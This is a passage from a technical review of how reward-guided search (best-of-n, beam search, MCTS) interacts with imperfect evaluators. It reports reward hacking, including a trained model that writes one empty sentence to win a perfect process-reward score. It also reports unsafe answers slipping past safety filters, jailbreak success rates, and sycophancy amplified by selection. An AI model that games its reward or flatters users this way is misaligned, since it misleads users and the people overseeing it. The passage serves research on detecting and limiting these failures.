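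Their theory also implies that the search budget should grow with the amount of data. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n, so the largest useful n grows as M raised to a power between ½ and 1. In their model, searching further brings no gain, and with a proxy that has errors like those in the 1% example, it would make the result worse.

### Choosing at every step

A tree search selects repeatedly, and it does so using scores for unfinished text, which are usually less reliable. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, analyse one such choice. One candidate step is correct and n − 1 are wrong, the correct one is better by Δ, and every score has independent normal noise with standard deviation σ. The best wrong score grows roughly as σ√(2 log(n − 1)), so it overtakes the correct candidate's expected score when n exceeds

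1 + exp(Δ²/(2σ²))

This is about 3 candidates when Δ equals σ, 8 when Δ is 2σ, and 91 when Δ is 3σ. A modest improvement in the scorer therefore allows a much wider search.

The paper presents this number as the point beyond which search is expected to make results worse, but its assumptions do not support that. If the noise in the scores is equal and independent across candidates, the correct candidate is more likely to score highest than any particular wrong one. Picking the highest score therefore beats picking at random, whatever the number of candidates n. Such noise limits the benefit of search, but search does worse than no search only if the scorer tends to favour wrong steps.

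Experiments on 5,975 questions in ten subjects used the same search with two scorers, the language model's own confidence in its text and a process reward model (PRM) called Math-Shepherd. With the PRM, keeping four partial answers instead of one raised accuracy by 8.9 points for Mistral, 6.2 for Llama and 3.4 for Qwen. With confidence as the scorer, the same change hardly affected Qwen's accuracy but lowered Llama's by 5.4 points and Mistral's by 3.9. Llama's loss is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance. If the losses are real, they probably occur because the models are often confident in fluent but wrong steps.

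### Why guided search loses at large budgets

In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) compared best-of-n, beam search and a version of beam search that looks ahead, on competition mathematics. Their first PRM, trained on a public set of human step labels, was easy to exploit even with plain best-of-n. They suspected this was because GPT-4 had written the labelled solutions, while their own generator was a PaLM 2 model. They trained a new PRM on PaLM 2's own solutions, estimating each step's value by completing the solution many times from that point. With this PRM, the best search method depended on how hard a question was for the model. By choosing the method to suit the difficulty, they nearly matched best-of-n with a quarter of the computation at some budgets.

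Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, found that guided search beats repeated sampling at small budgets but falls behind as budgets grow. Their guided search was a step-by-step beam search, while repeated sampling writes whole solutions independently and discards none. They tested two 7-billion-parameter models with two evaluators (a PRM and a value model that predicts whether the final answer will be right) on two problem sets, GSM8K and the harder MATH. On GSM8K, PRM-guided search led by more than 20 points when each method produced one solution. Repeated sampling had overtaken it by the time each method produced 16 solutions, and led by about 5 points at 32. On MATH, repeated sampling overtook value-guided search at four solutions and led by about 20 points at 32.

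For DeepSeekMath 7B, the table shows guided search's lead over repeated sampling, in percentage points, at three of the five difficulty levels in MATH. A negative number means guided search was behind.

| Difficulty | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | PRM, 1 solution | PRM, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
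| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Removing Level 5 problems from the training data widened the value model's deficit on them from 23.9 to 32.8 points. In these comparisons, guided search had the advantage of generating far more text per finished solution, because it wrote eight candidate steps for every path it kept. But the comparisons measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the solutions is right. This favours repeated sampling because it ignores the difficulty of identifying the right solution.

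Yu and colleagues traced the failures by looking for valid paths, partial solutions from which the model reached the right answer in at least one of several attempts. Between 77% and 89% of failed value-guided searches had valid paths at some step but kept none. In the rest, the model failed to write any valid path at some step. They also tested the first selection step alone, with up to 256 candidates. With more candidates, more problems had valid paths available, but the evaluators' success at keeping one rose only slightly, levelled off or fell. Failures were most common where valid paths were scarce. Choosing partly at random instead of strictly by score kept valid paths more often, which supports the diagnosis that the evaluators were discarding them.

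Most applications need only one answer, and the evidence for these is less dramatic. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with its matching PRM on 23 sets of problems. Best-of-8, using the PRM's score for the last step, averaged 72.7% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for beam search and 71.2% for MCTS. Neither difference from best-of-8 was statistically significant, but both searches generated considerably more text. A method that always extended the highest-scoring partial solution did much worse, at 46.0%.

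The correlation between the PRM's scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. The scores were also less accurate on types of problems absent from the PRM's training data. MCTS performed relatively well, which Cinquin and colleagues attribute to its use of the PRM only on finished solutions. Greedy search was no more accurate when it sampled 20 candidates per step instead of 6.

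A search may do better by consulting scores for partial solutions less often if those scores are unreliable. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling*, varied how many steps the model writes between checks. Checking after every step is beam search, and checking only at the end is best-of-n. On 500 MATH problems, checking a strong generator every three steps gave a peak accuracy about 4 points higher than checking it every step. It also reached about 88% with a quarter of the computation that beam search needed for 87.5%. A weaker generator without mathematical training did best with a check at every step. At the lowest compute budgets, frequent checks were usually safer for all the models.

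*Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026), a theoretical paper, analyses beam search with limited computation and imperfect evaluators. It concludes that beam search has a fundamental advantage over methods that judge whole answers, including best-of-n. This need not conflict with the experiments, in which guided search does well at small budgets and the losses appear when the budget grows but the evaluator stays the same.

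### What happens when training exploits a process reward model

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) show in *Reward Under Attack* that a PRM can give high scores to incorrect reasoning. They trained a small Qwen model by reinforcement learning on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, with a PRM's score as the only reward. Their summary reports rewards above 0.9 with accuracy below 4%, and the two PRMs failed in different ways. Because the experiment used training rather than search, the optimisation could change the model itself.

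In training with a PRM called Skywork, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never passed 3–4%. To see where the gain came from, the team had another model reword the solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the original model's solutions earned an average reward of 0.246 and the trained model's earned 0.641. Rewording the trained model's solutions lowered their average to 0.472, so the team attributes 43% of the gain to style. The other 57% survived rewording, but it cannot reflect much better mathematics, because accuracy stayed close to zero. The problems were probably too hard for such a small model. The experiment therefore shows reward rising without any benefit, but accuracy was too low for it to show much of a fall.

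With Qwen's PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The trained model wrote one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, then stopped. This PRM identifies the first wrong step, and a solution's score was the lowest score among its steps. A solution that makes no mathematical claims has no wrong step, so it gets the highest score.

Cinquin and colleagues used the same Qwen PRM for search without this failure. When they ranked eight complete solutions by their lowest step score, 72.2% of the chosen answers were correct, close to the best result in their study. Their much stronger generator explains part of the difference. The n-fold cap probably explains another part, since best-of-8 can make an empty solution at most eight times as likely, whatever score the PRM gives it. Training has no such limit, because each update makes the empty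 solution a little more likely and the next round of samples comes from the updated model.

Search that selects at every step lies between these cases. It can most easily find exploits made of many small choices, each fairly common in the model's own writing, such as a confident connecting phrase or a step that restates the problem. A search guided by the lowest step score could also favour branches that put off making any claim, since every real step risks lowering the score. The experiments described here don't show this, but the much looser cap on selecting at every step allows it.

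Larger or differently built PRMs may be harder to exploit. Tiwari and colleagues also used gradients to find 100-token strings that raise the scores of flawed solutions. These strings raised the smaller Skywork model's average score on new flawed solutions from 0.305 to 0.924. The 7-billion-parameter version's score rose only from 0.320 to 0.377, and the score from Qwen's PRM fell. A search that samples from a language model is very unlikely to find such strings.

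### Pruning, promotion and drift

The experiments involve three different failures, and a fall in the quality of the final answer does not reveal which one occurred.

The main failure that Yu and colleagues describe is that the search prunes good branches. This can happen even if the final scorer is perfect, because it scores only the branches that earlier steps kept. To detect the problem, a developer can complete some of the discarded branches and check how many turn out well. The search could also lose a refusal that would have come late in an answer, if the opening scores badly and the branch is dropped before the refusal appears. Best-of-n cannot fail in this way because it finishes every answer before choosing one.

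*Promoting bad branches* means choosing a worse answer at the end when a good one is still available. In the study by Cinquin and colleagues, at least one of eight solutions was right for 79.8% of problems on average, but best-of-8 returned a right one for only 72.7%. In the other cases, about 7% of problems, the PRM ranked a wrong solution above a right one. As the 1% example shows, more samples help only if the evaluator's errors do not favour bad answers. In that example, the frequency of overrated answers determines how many samples can be drawn before quality begins to fall.

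An evaluator's accuracy changes when search selects text unlike its training data. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimisation moves a model towards outputs that were rare in that data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. Accuracy on ordinary samples is then a poor guide to accuracy on the answers a search selects, so a developer has to measure it on those answers directly. Best-of-n moves away from the training data slowly if the evaluator learned from the same model's samples. The best of 100 answers is typically the kind of text the model writes about once in 100 attempts, and a large training set will contain many such texts. Selecting at every step can reach text the model would write once in many thousands of attempts, which the training data may not contain at all. Switching to a different generator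 can cause the same problem with hardly any search, as Snell and colleagues suspected when best-of-n exploited their first PRM.

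## Whether refusals, harmlessness and honesty survive selection by reward

A drop in overall quality does not show which behaviours changed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formula for how much best-of-n changes the rate of any one behaviour. The change equals n times the covariance, across the policy's answers, between showing the behaviour and F^(n−1), where F is again the probability that a fresh sample scores no higher than the answer. The formula holds when no single answer is very likely, as with long text. A behaviour therefore becomes more common if the answers that show it have a higher average F^(n−1) than the rest. At n = 100, these averages depend almost entirely on the top few per cent of scores.

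Selection by reward can therefore favor the behavior with the lower average score. In an example adapted from Shapira and colleagues, half of a policy's answers agree with a user's mistake and score 1. The other half correct the mistake, and of these, 95% score 0 and 5% are excellent and score 2. Agreeing answers thus average 1, while corrections average 0.1. When the highest-scoring of four samples is chosen, the share of agreeing answers rises from 50% to 85%. With 100 samples it falls to 8%, because the search now usually finds an excellent correction. Testing with only a few samples would therefore be misleading, because agreement becomes more common at first.

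### Safety hacking

Many systems filter answers for safety before they rank them. In constrained best-of-n, a program samples n answers, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the highest-scoring answer that remains. If nothing passes, it returns no answer. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) defines *safety hacking* as returning an answer that passes the filter but is unsafe. The paper divides this risk into contamination, which is the share of unsafe answers among those that pass, and amplification, which is what ranking by reward adds to that share.

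Their bounds compare the two groups' chances of a high score. For any score t, let A be the probability that a single sample is safe, passes the filter and scores above t, and let B be the same probability for an unsafe sample. If no safe sample beats t and at least one unsafe sample does, an unsafe answer wins. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at least

(1 − A)^n − (1 − A − B)^n

Exchanging the two groups gives the cases in which a safe answer must win, so the probability is at most

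1 − (1 − B)^n + (1 − A − B)^n

Suppose that 1% of samples are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe answer. Then A is 0 and B is 0.01, and the probability of safety hacking is at least 63% at n = 100 and at least 99% at n = 500. If A and B are both 0.01, the probability at n = 100 could be anywhere from 23% to 77%. The probability approaches 100% as n grows if high scores become rare sufficiently faster among safe answers than among unsafe ones.

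Good average accuracy does not prevent safety hacking. Wachi and colleagues construct a case with two possible answers, in which both the filter and the reward model err only on the unsafe one. If each sample has probability ε of being that answer, the probability of safety hacking with n samples is 1 − (1 − ε)^n, the highest that any scorer could cause. If ε is 0.1%, the average errors are tiny, but safety hacking is 95% likely with 3,000 samples.

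Another simulation tested a less extreme case. Of the policy's answers, 39% were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the other 60%. Safe answers had a true reward of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2, but the reward model's errors had a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe answers and 1.0 for unsafe ones. Among selected answers that passed, the unsafe share rose from 2.3% at n = 1 to 99.96% at n = 8,192, and the average true reward fell from 0.786 to 0.200. The same settings imply an unsafe share of about 14% at n = 100 and 69% at n = 1,000, so a developer who stopped testing at a few dozen samples would have seen little of the problem.

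When they reduced the spread of the reward model's errors on unsafe answers to 0.2 as well, the share of unsafe selections fell to zero by n = 32. The filter made the same mistakes in both simulations. Whether more sampling made the system safer or almost always unsafe depended only on how widely the reward model's errors varied on the unsafe answers that the filter had passed.

### One filter, two reward models

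Wachi and colleagues then tested real models on 714 harmful requests from three public collections. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each request. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, filtered the answers, and the team used labels from a separate HarmBench classifier as a proxy for true safety. They ranked the same answers with two open reward models, Beaver and Skywork. The table shows how often the selected answer was unsafe, as a percentage of cases where at least one answer passed the filter.

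| | Beaver | Skywork |
|---|---|---|
| One sample | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| Best-of-256 | 13.4% | 6.8% |
| Part with no safe answer to choose | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Part where an unsafe answer outscored every safe one | 11.7% | 5.3% |

(The parts do not add up exactly because of rounding.)

The policy, the filter's decisions and the labels were identical, so the opposite trends must come from the ranking. Larger samples almost always included a safe answer, which by itself should have made the system safer. But with Beaver, a larger share of the unsafe answers than of the safe ones received the very highest scores. With Skywork, the highest-scoring safe answers scored above the highest-scoring unsafe ones. Beaver's developers trained it to score helpfulness and trained a second model, which this pipeline did not use, to score harm. That probably explains part of the difference, though the experiment did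 not test it. It also fits the concern about Ouyang and colleagues' training data, in which labellers put helpfulness first even for potentially harmful requests.

Replacing Llama Guard with Google's ShieldGemma filter gave a similar but weaker result. Unsafe selections under Beaver rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, with standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 points. When both safe and unsafe answers had passed, Beaver chose an unsafe one 35% of the time. These figures imply that both kinds were available for about 39% of requests at n = 256. A scorer that always ranked safe answers first would have returned an unsafe answer for 1% of requests, and one that always ranked them last would have done so for about 40%. Beaver's rate is closer to the first, so the large increase in the simulation is a poor guide to how much harm an ordinary reward model does at this scale.

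These percentages leave out cases in which every answer failed the filter. With ShieldGemma, such cases fell from 14.2% at n = 1 to 1.3% at n = 256, because more samples give more chances that one passes. If these cases are counted as safe, the share of all requests that received an unsafe answer rose from roughly 10.4% to 14.6%. These are the relevant figures for a developer who treats "no answer" as a refusal.

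Some apparent safety hacking may be labelling error, since the test counts disagreements between two imperfect classifiers. Such errors are unlikely to explain the reversal between reward models, because both rankings used the same labels. A more serious gap is that the experiment counted unsafe answers but not refusals, so a harmless answer could be a refusal, a misunderstanding of the request or safe advice. GPT-5-mini also scored the selected answers, marking down both unsafe and useless ones. With Beaver as the reward model, this score fell as n grew, while Beaver's own score rose.

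### Constrained pessimistic sampling

The remedy that Wachi and colleagues propose, constrained pessimistic sampling, chooses among the filtered answers partly at random. The program first clips every reward to a fixed range, so that an extreme score counts no more than the top of the range. It then gives each answer with clipped reward r the weight

max(0, (r − λ) / β)

and sets λ so that the weights average 1. Finally, it draws one answer with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose five answers pass, with rewards of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4. With β = 1, the top three have chances of 13%, 33% and 53%, and the other two are never chosen. With β = 10, the chances range only from 16% to 24%.

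No weight can exceed 1 + R/β, where R is the width of the reward range, so the method multiplies contamination by at most that factor, however many answers the program samples. In the simulation, R was 4 and contamination was 2.5%, so with β = 1 the share of unsafe selections could not exceed 12.5%. The paper's general theorem, which covers any method that stays close to the filtered policy, gives a looser bound of 34%. The measured share stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every number of samples tested. A smaller β brings the method closer to plain selection, and at β = 0.02 the share reached 15.2% with 8,192 samples.

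With Skywork at n = 256, the method returned an unsafe answer 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for constrained best-of-n, which always takes the top answer. Skywork's highest-scoring answers were usually safe, so sometimes choosing a lower-scoring answer made unsafe ones more common. The method keeps the rate of unsafe answers close to the rate among answers that pass the filter, which limits improvement as well as harm. A developer who has checked that a reward model's top-scoring answers are usually safe may do better without it. For an unknown reward model, the method protects against the kind of increase seen in the simulation, but it cannot remove an unsafe answer that the filter has let through.

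### Harmlessness under beam search and MCTS

These bounds all assume that the program samples answers independently, which excludes beam search and MCTS. Wachi and colleagues suspect that a search that repeatedly steers the text towards high scores could amplify the filter's errors more, but neither their theory nor their experiments show this.

In *SAFFRON-1*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured harmlessness under both kinds of tree search, using a safety model, a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard, as the evaluator. Llama 3 8B wrote up to 32 tokens in reply to harmful requests, and an attack forced each reply to begin by complying. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on two sets of requests when every search method had the same computing budget.

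| Method | Ai2 Refusals | Harmful HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 66.0% | 89.7% |
| MCTS | 43.5% | 79.4% |
| Beam search | 41.5% | 75.8% |
| Best-of-n | 28.5% | 58.2% |

Every search method made the model safer, but best-of-n helped most. Qiu and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to inefficiency, because tree search calls the evaluator many times for each answer it completes. Their own beam search uses a model that scores every possible next token in one call, and it reduced the success rates to 17.5% and 40.9%, so tree search need not do worse than best-of-n on safety. They also suggest that tree search suffers because open-ended replies do not allow majority voting, but best-of-n did not use voting either, so this cannot explain the gap.

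In a smaller test, increasing the branches per node in beam search from two to four lowered the success rate from 78% to 56% and took 2.6 times the computation. Extending the MCTS lookahead by two steps lowered the rate only from 90.6% to 87.5%. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 32 requests, in which case the MCTS results would differ by one request.

An earlier method has the policy judge its own branches. *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023) builds a tree of short pieces of text and chooses branches with a PUCT rule. At each new piece, it prompts the policy to classify the reply so far as harmful (−1) or harmless (+1). It does this twice, with the answer options swapped, to cancel any preference for option A or B. It also applies part of each score and visit to neighbouring branches with a similar meaning. This could help refusals, because differently worded refusals can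 then share credit instead of splitting the visits.

On prompts from HH-RLHF, the search raised the share of harmless replies from LLaMA 30B from 82% to 97% without making replies less helpful. That model had no preference training, so the test shows that search can add harmlessness but provides little evidence about whether trained harmlessness carries over. Li and colleagues also tested LLaMA-2-chat 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, and found that the search improved truthfulness on TruthfulQA by 5%. Few other tests have measured truthfulness under tree search with a preference-trained policy.

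In both studies, the evaluator scored the same property that the researchers then measured, as it did when Liu and colleagues reduced toxicity with MCTS. These experiments show that tree search can strengthen a behaviour when the evaluator rewards it directly. The Beaver result concerns the more worrying case, in which the evaluator mainly rewards something else. *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (Nahin, Askari and colleagues, 2026) stress-tested both best-of-n and MCTS, and found that search returned unsafe answers more often when the candidates were less varied.

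### Sycophancy under best-of-n

Sycophancy means seeking the user's approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a mistake. It offers a partial test of honesty, because researchers can check whether a model gives the right answer when the user expresses no opinion. The standard early study is Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They examined four forms of it, and their best-of-n experiment covered these three:

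- **Feedback sycophancy** is praising a text more when the user likes it.
- **Answer sycophancy** is shifting an answer towards what the user believes.
- **Mimicry sycophancy** is repeating a user's error, in this case a poem credited to the wrong poet.

The mimicry test comes closest to measuring honesty, because the team first checked that each assistant they surveyed could name the true poet.

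In the search experiment, the reward model used to train Claude 2 picked the best of n answers to each prompt, with n up to 32. The answers came from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful. As n grew, answer and mimicry sycophancy fell, while feedback sycophancy rose. When Anthropic trained Claude 2 by reinforcement learning against the same reward model, mimicry sycophancy rose. The starting models and prompts differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of training, but it does show that a best-of-n result may not hold for RLHF even with the same reward model.

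The team also gave the reward model a modified conversation in which the user had first asked for truthful answers. Selection with this version consistently produced less sycophantic answers from the same candidates, so the ordinary reward model had been passing over less sycophantic answers.

A harder test used 266 common misconceptions and a model instructed to be sycophantic. For the most difficult misconceptions, best-of-4,096 with the ordinary reward model still returned a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time. An ideal scorer that always ranked truthful answers first would have returned a sycophantic answer about 25% of the time, because in those cases none of the samples was truthful. So for about half of the most difficult misconceptions, the samples included a truthful answer, but the reward model ranked a sycophantic one above it.

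Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, confirmed the rise in feedback sycophancy with open models. OpenChat-3.5 commented on 300 poems, and the reward model UltraRM chose among up to 32 comments on each. The more comments it could choose from, the more the selected feedback depended on whether the user had claimed to like the poem. They also trained a simple classifier to detect sycophancy from the reward model's internal activations and subtracted its output from the reward. With this penalty, larger samples made the feedback less sycophantic. The same model wrote the candidates in both cases, so whether larger samples raised or lowered sycophancy again depended on the scorer.

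Shapira and colleagues offer an explanation for these mixed results. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that gave the correct answer, and scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. When the researchers then ran best-of-n with a separate model that had not been through RLHF, sycophancy rose with n on those questions and fell on the others. Average sycophancy can therefore fall even when search increases it on a substantial minority of questions, which may be what happened to answer sycophancy in the study by Sharma and colleagues.

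The 30–40% figure is uncertain because the instructions to agree or correct may also have changed the tone of the replies. A reward model that gives higher scores to an encouraging tone would then appear to favour agreement. Changing the reward model reversed the trend for harmful requests, but for sycophancy the share was similar across all three reward models tested, which included a version of Beaver but not Skywork.

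The preference data may explain why the effect varies between prompts. Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF and found that matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people chose, although people also favoured truthful replies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three datasets, accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred replies were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Rewarding justified agreement does not teach flattery, but a reward model may still learn to reward agreement in general if it cannot tell whether the user is right. This is most likely with difficult misconceptions.

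### What nobody has measured under tree search

Tree search researchers have rarely studied refusals, harmlessness or honesty. The survey by Wei and colleagues lists alignment and safety among the uses of MCTS for generating training data, but not among its uses at test time.

No one seems to have published a measurement of sycophancy under beam search or MCTS. Honesty in the strict sense also appears untested, since TruthfulQA compares answers with the facts rather than with what the model believes. Rafailov and colleagues found that summaries grew longer as they added beams, but there is no comparable test for other aspects of style, such as tone. Refusals still need a simple experiment that records how often a preference-trained model refuses ordinary harmful requests in single samples, then repeats the same requests under a tree search guided by a general reward model.

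Tree search could return more sycophantic answers than best-of-n does with the same policy and reward model if it drops corrections before their explanations appear. In an example from Shapira and colleagues, a user wrongly suggests that muscle can turn into fat. The sycophantic reply begins by telling the user they are right, and the other begins with a correction. A search that selects block by block would have to choose between them after a few words, before either had given its reasons. In the misconceptions test by Sharma and colleagues, the reward model scored polished sycophantic replies above bare corrections 95% of the time, but corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher.

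## Methods that limit exploitation or enforce a safety constraint during search

When an evaluator makes errors, a search can rely less on its score, or it can add a second score for harm, with a limit on how high that score can go. Most of these methods choose among complete answers, so it is unclear how well they would work in a search that chooses among partial ones.

### Choosing at random from the top

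A quantilizer picks at random among the highest-scoring options instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in *Quantilizers* (2016), a theoretical paper about AI systems in general. With the top share q set to 10%, a program could draw 1,000 answers from a language model, rank them by score and return one of the top 100 at random.

An answer that the policy gives with probability p appears on average 1,000p times among the samples, and the program returns each copy with a probability of at most 1 in 100. The answer's probability can therefore rise to at most 10p, or p/q in general. If harm is never negative, the expected harm of the quantilizer's answer is therefore at most 1/q times that of a single sample. This bound holds for any scorer, and even for harms that nobody has thought to measure. But it is proportional to the expected harm of a single sample, so it gives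 little protection if the policy's samples are already harmful.

Best-of-n has a similar cap, n, but n is also the number of answers the program draws. A quantilizer can draw more samples to rank answers more precisely without loosening its cap. With a cap of 10, a quantilizer picks from the top tenth of answers, which average the 95th percentile, while best-of-10 averages about the 91st. Taylor proves that no other method with the same guarantee has a higher expected score.

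A quantilizer works well only if q is several times larger than the share of answers that the scorer badly overrates. In the earlier example, 1% of answers had a quality of −3 but a score of 5. With q = 10%, one returned answer in ten is overrated and the average quality is about 1.32, compared with 1.10 for best-of-10. With q = 1%, every returned answer is overrated and the average quality is −3, which is worse than the −0.98 for best-of-100.

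### Tuning how hard to select

Soft best-of-n draws n answers and returns one, chosen with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). At λ = 0 the choice is uniformly random, and as λ grows the method becomes ordinary best-of-n. If λ stays fixed while n grows, the distribution of the returned answer approaches the RLHF solution with β = 1/λ.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes a simpler way to sample from nearly the same distribution. The method, best-of-Poisson, runs ordinary best-of-n but draws n at random each time, as one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. If the reward is an answer's rank among the policy's answers, the KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than that of the RLHF solution with the same average reward. A developer can therefore approximate many strengths of KL penalty by changing only μ.

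They also describe four ways true quality can change as selection gets stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (reward hacking), or fall and then rise, which they call reward grokking. The sycophancy example adapted from Shapira and colleagues followed the last pattern, with corrections becoming rarer at n = 4 but common at n = 100. For best-of-n, the pattern depends on whether quality increases with score at the very bottom and very top of the score range.

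Their theorem is too strong in ruling out every other pattern for any bounded measure of quality. Suppose the good answers are those with scores between the 30th and 99th percentiles, plus the top 0.01%. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 69% of the time at n = 1, 95% at n = 4, 5.5% at n = 500 and 63% at n = 10,000, so quality rises, falls and rises again. The theorem's conclusion does hold for best-of-n if quality has at most one turning point when plotted against the score's rank.

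HedgeTune, their tuning method, looks for the turning point in three steps:

1. Collect a sample of answers with both the evaluator's score and a measure of true quality, such as a rating from a larger model that is too expensive to use in every search.
2. Convert the evaluator's scores to ranks u between 0 and 1, and estimate the true quality t(u) at each rank.
3. Find the setting at which stronger selection stops changing the average true quality. For best-of-n, this is the n that solves

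∫ t(u) (1 + n log u) u^(n−1) du = 0, with u running from 0 to 1

If quality changes direction more than once, this equation has several solutions, and one of them may be the worst setting instead of the best. Using the same data to calculate average quality at a range of n values avoids that risk.

In one test, Khalaf and colleagues used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and made the evaluator wrong only on the 5% it scored highest. Once n reached about 50, soft best-of-n with the best λ achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n. They also trained small reward models on preferences from a larger one, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. When true reward rose and then fell, the tuned methods stopped at or near the peak. When an evaluator's scores conflicted with the true reward at every strength of selection, the best λ was zero, which means no selection.

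### Pessimism about rare answers

In the RLHF solution, overestimating an answer's score by 10β multiplies its odds by about 22,000. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, replace the exponential with max(0, (r − λ)/β), the same weights that constrained pessimistic sampling applies to filtered answers. Multiplying the reference policy's probabilities by these weights gives the exact solution when the objective penalizes chi-squared divergence instead of KL divergence. Chi-squared divergence here is half the average of (ratio − 1)² over the reference policy's answers, where the ratio is an answer's new probability divided by its old one. The squared term heavily penalizes giving a rare answer a much higher probability. They call this pessimism because high scores count for little on answers that the policy rarely writes.

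The program samples from this distribution as follows:

1. It draws N answers, scores them and finds the λ that makes their weights average 1.
2. It draws further answers one at a time and accepts each with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest possible weight.
3. It returns the first answer that it accepts.

With the five rewards from the earlier example (0 to 4) and β = 1, the program always accepts an answer that scores 4, accepts a 3 about 63% of the time and a 2 about 25% of the time, and never accepts a lower score.

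In the theory, ε is the evaluator's root-mean-square error on the policy's ordinary samples. The n-fold cap and the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality together imply that the average error on the answer best-of-n returns is at most √n × ε. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05, best-of-100 could overrate its answer by up to 0.5 on average. Huang and colleagues prove that, even with the best choice of n, best-of-n's loss from evaluator errors can shrink no faster than ε^(2/3). With a well-chosen β, their method's loss shrinks in proportion to ε, which is the best any method can guarantee in their setting. For a fixed β, the guarantee also holds for every sufficiently large N.

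The number of samples needed grows roughly with R/β, where R is the range of the rewards. Rejection sampling from the RLHF solution instead would take about exp(R/β) samples. At R/β = 10, that is about 22,000 samples, compared with a small multiple of ten.

The experimental results were less clear than the theory. On GSM8K, with the model Phi-3-Mini and a weak reward model of 1.4 billion parameters, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to single samples, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. With the strongest of four reward models, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic method by 12.4%. Many of the differences on the three sets of problems were within the margin of error. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues picked the best β but did not tune n for best-of-n. All the answers were simply right or wrong, and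 their theory predicts that well-tuned best-of-n does almost as well in that case.

### Caution

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, argue that chi-squared regularisation is too conservative in practice because it treats all unusual answers alike. Their method, caution, lowers the score of each answer by an estimate of how unfamiliar it is to the reward model:

1. Before any search, they take answers that the policy wrote to ordinary prompts and record the reward model's internal activations at one layer.
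2. They train a small network to predict those activations from the text.
3. During search, they measure the network's squared prediction error on each answer, subtract a multiple of it from the reward, and return the answer with the highest result.

Caution reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for visiting states that a predictor gets wrong. It needs prompts but no preference labels. It assumes that the reward model is accurate on typical answers and errs on unusual ones.

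The tests used a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the policy and the same weak reward model on which best-of-n had failed for Huang and colleagues. Yu, Wu and Block trained the predictor on GSM8K only. Each cell shows the best accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
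| Reward minus penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. The method in the last row ignores the reward and picks the most familiar answer. It did almost as well as the full method on GSM8K and better on the other two sets. Much of the benefit therefore came from avoiding a poor reward model, and the experiments provide less evidence about how caution would work with a good one. The choice of activations did matter, since accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512 never passed 74.9% when the predictor learned the outputs of a random network instead.

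Penalizing unusual answers should help preserve the policy's usual behavior. If a model refuses a request 99% of the time, a compliant answer is unusual and may score lower. The penalty could also lower the score of a rare but correct answer, and it would not prevent a harmful answer that the policy gives often. Yu, Wu and Block tested only reasoning problems, so these effects are conjectures.

### The case for ordinary best-of-n

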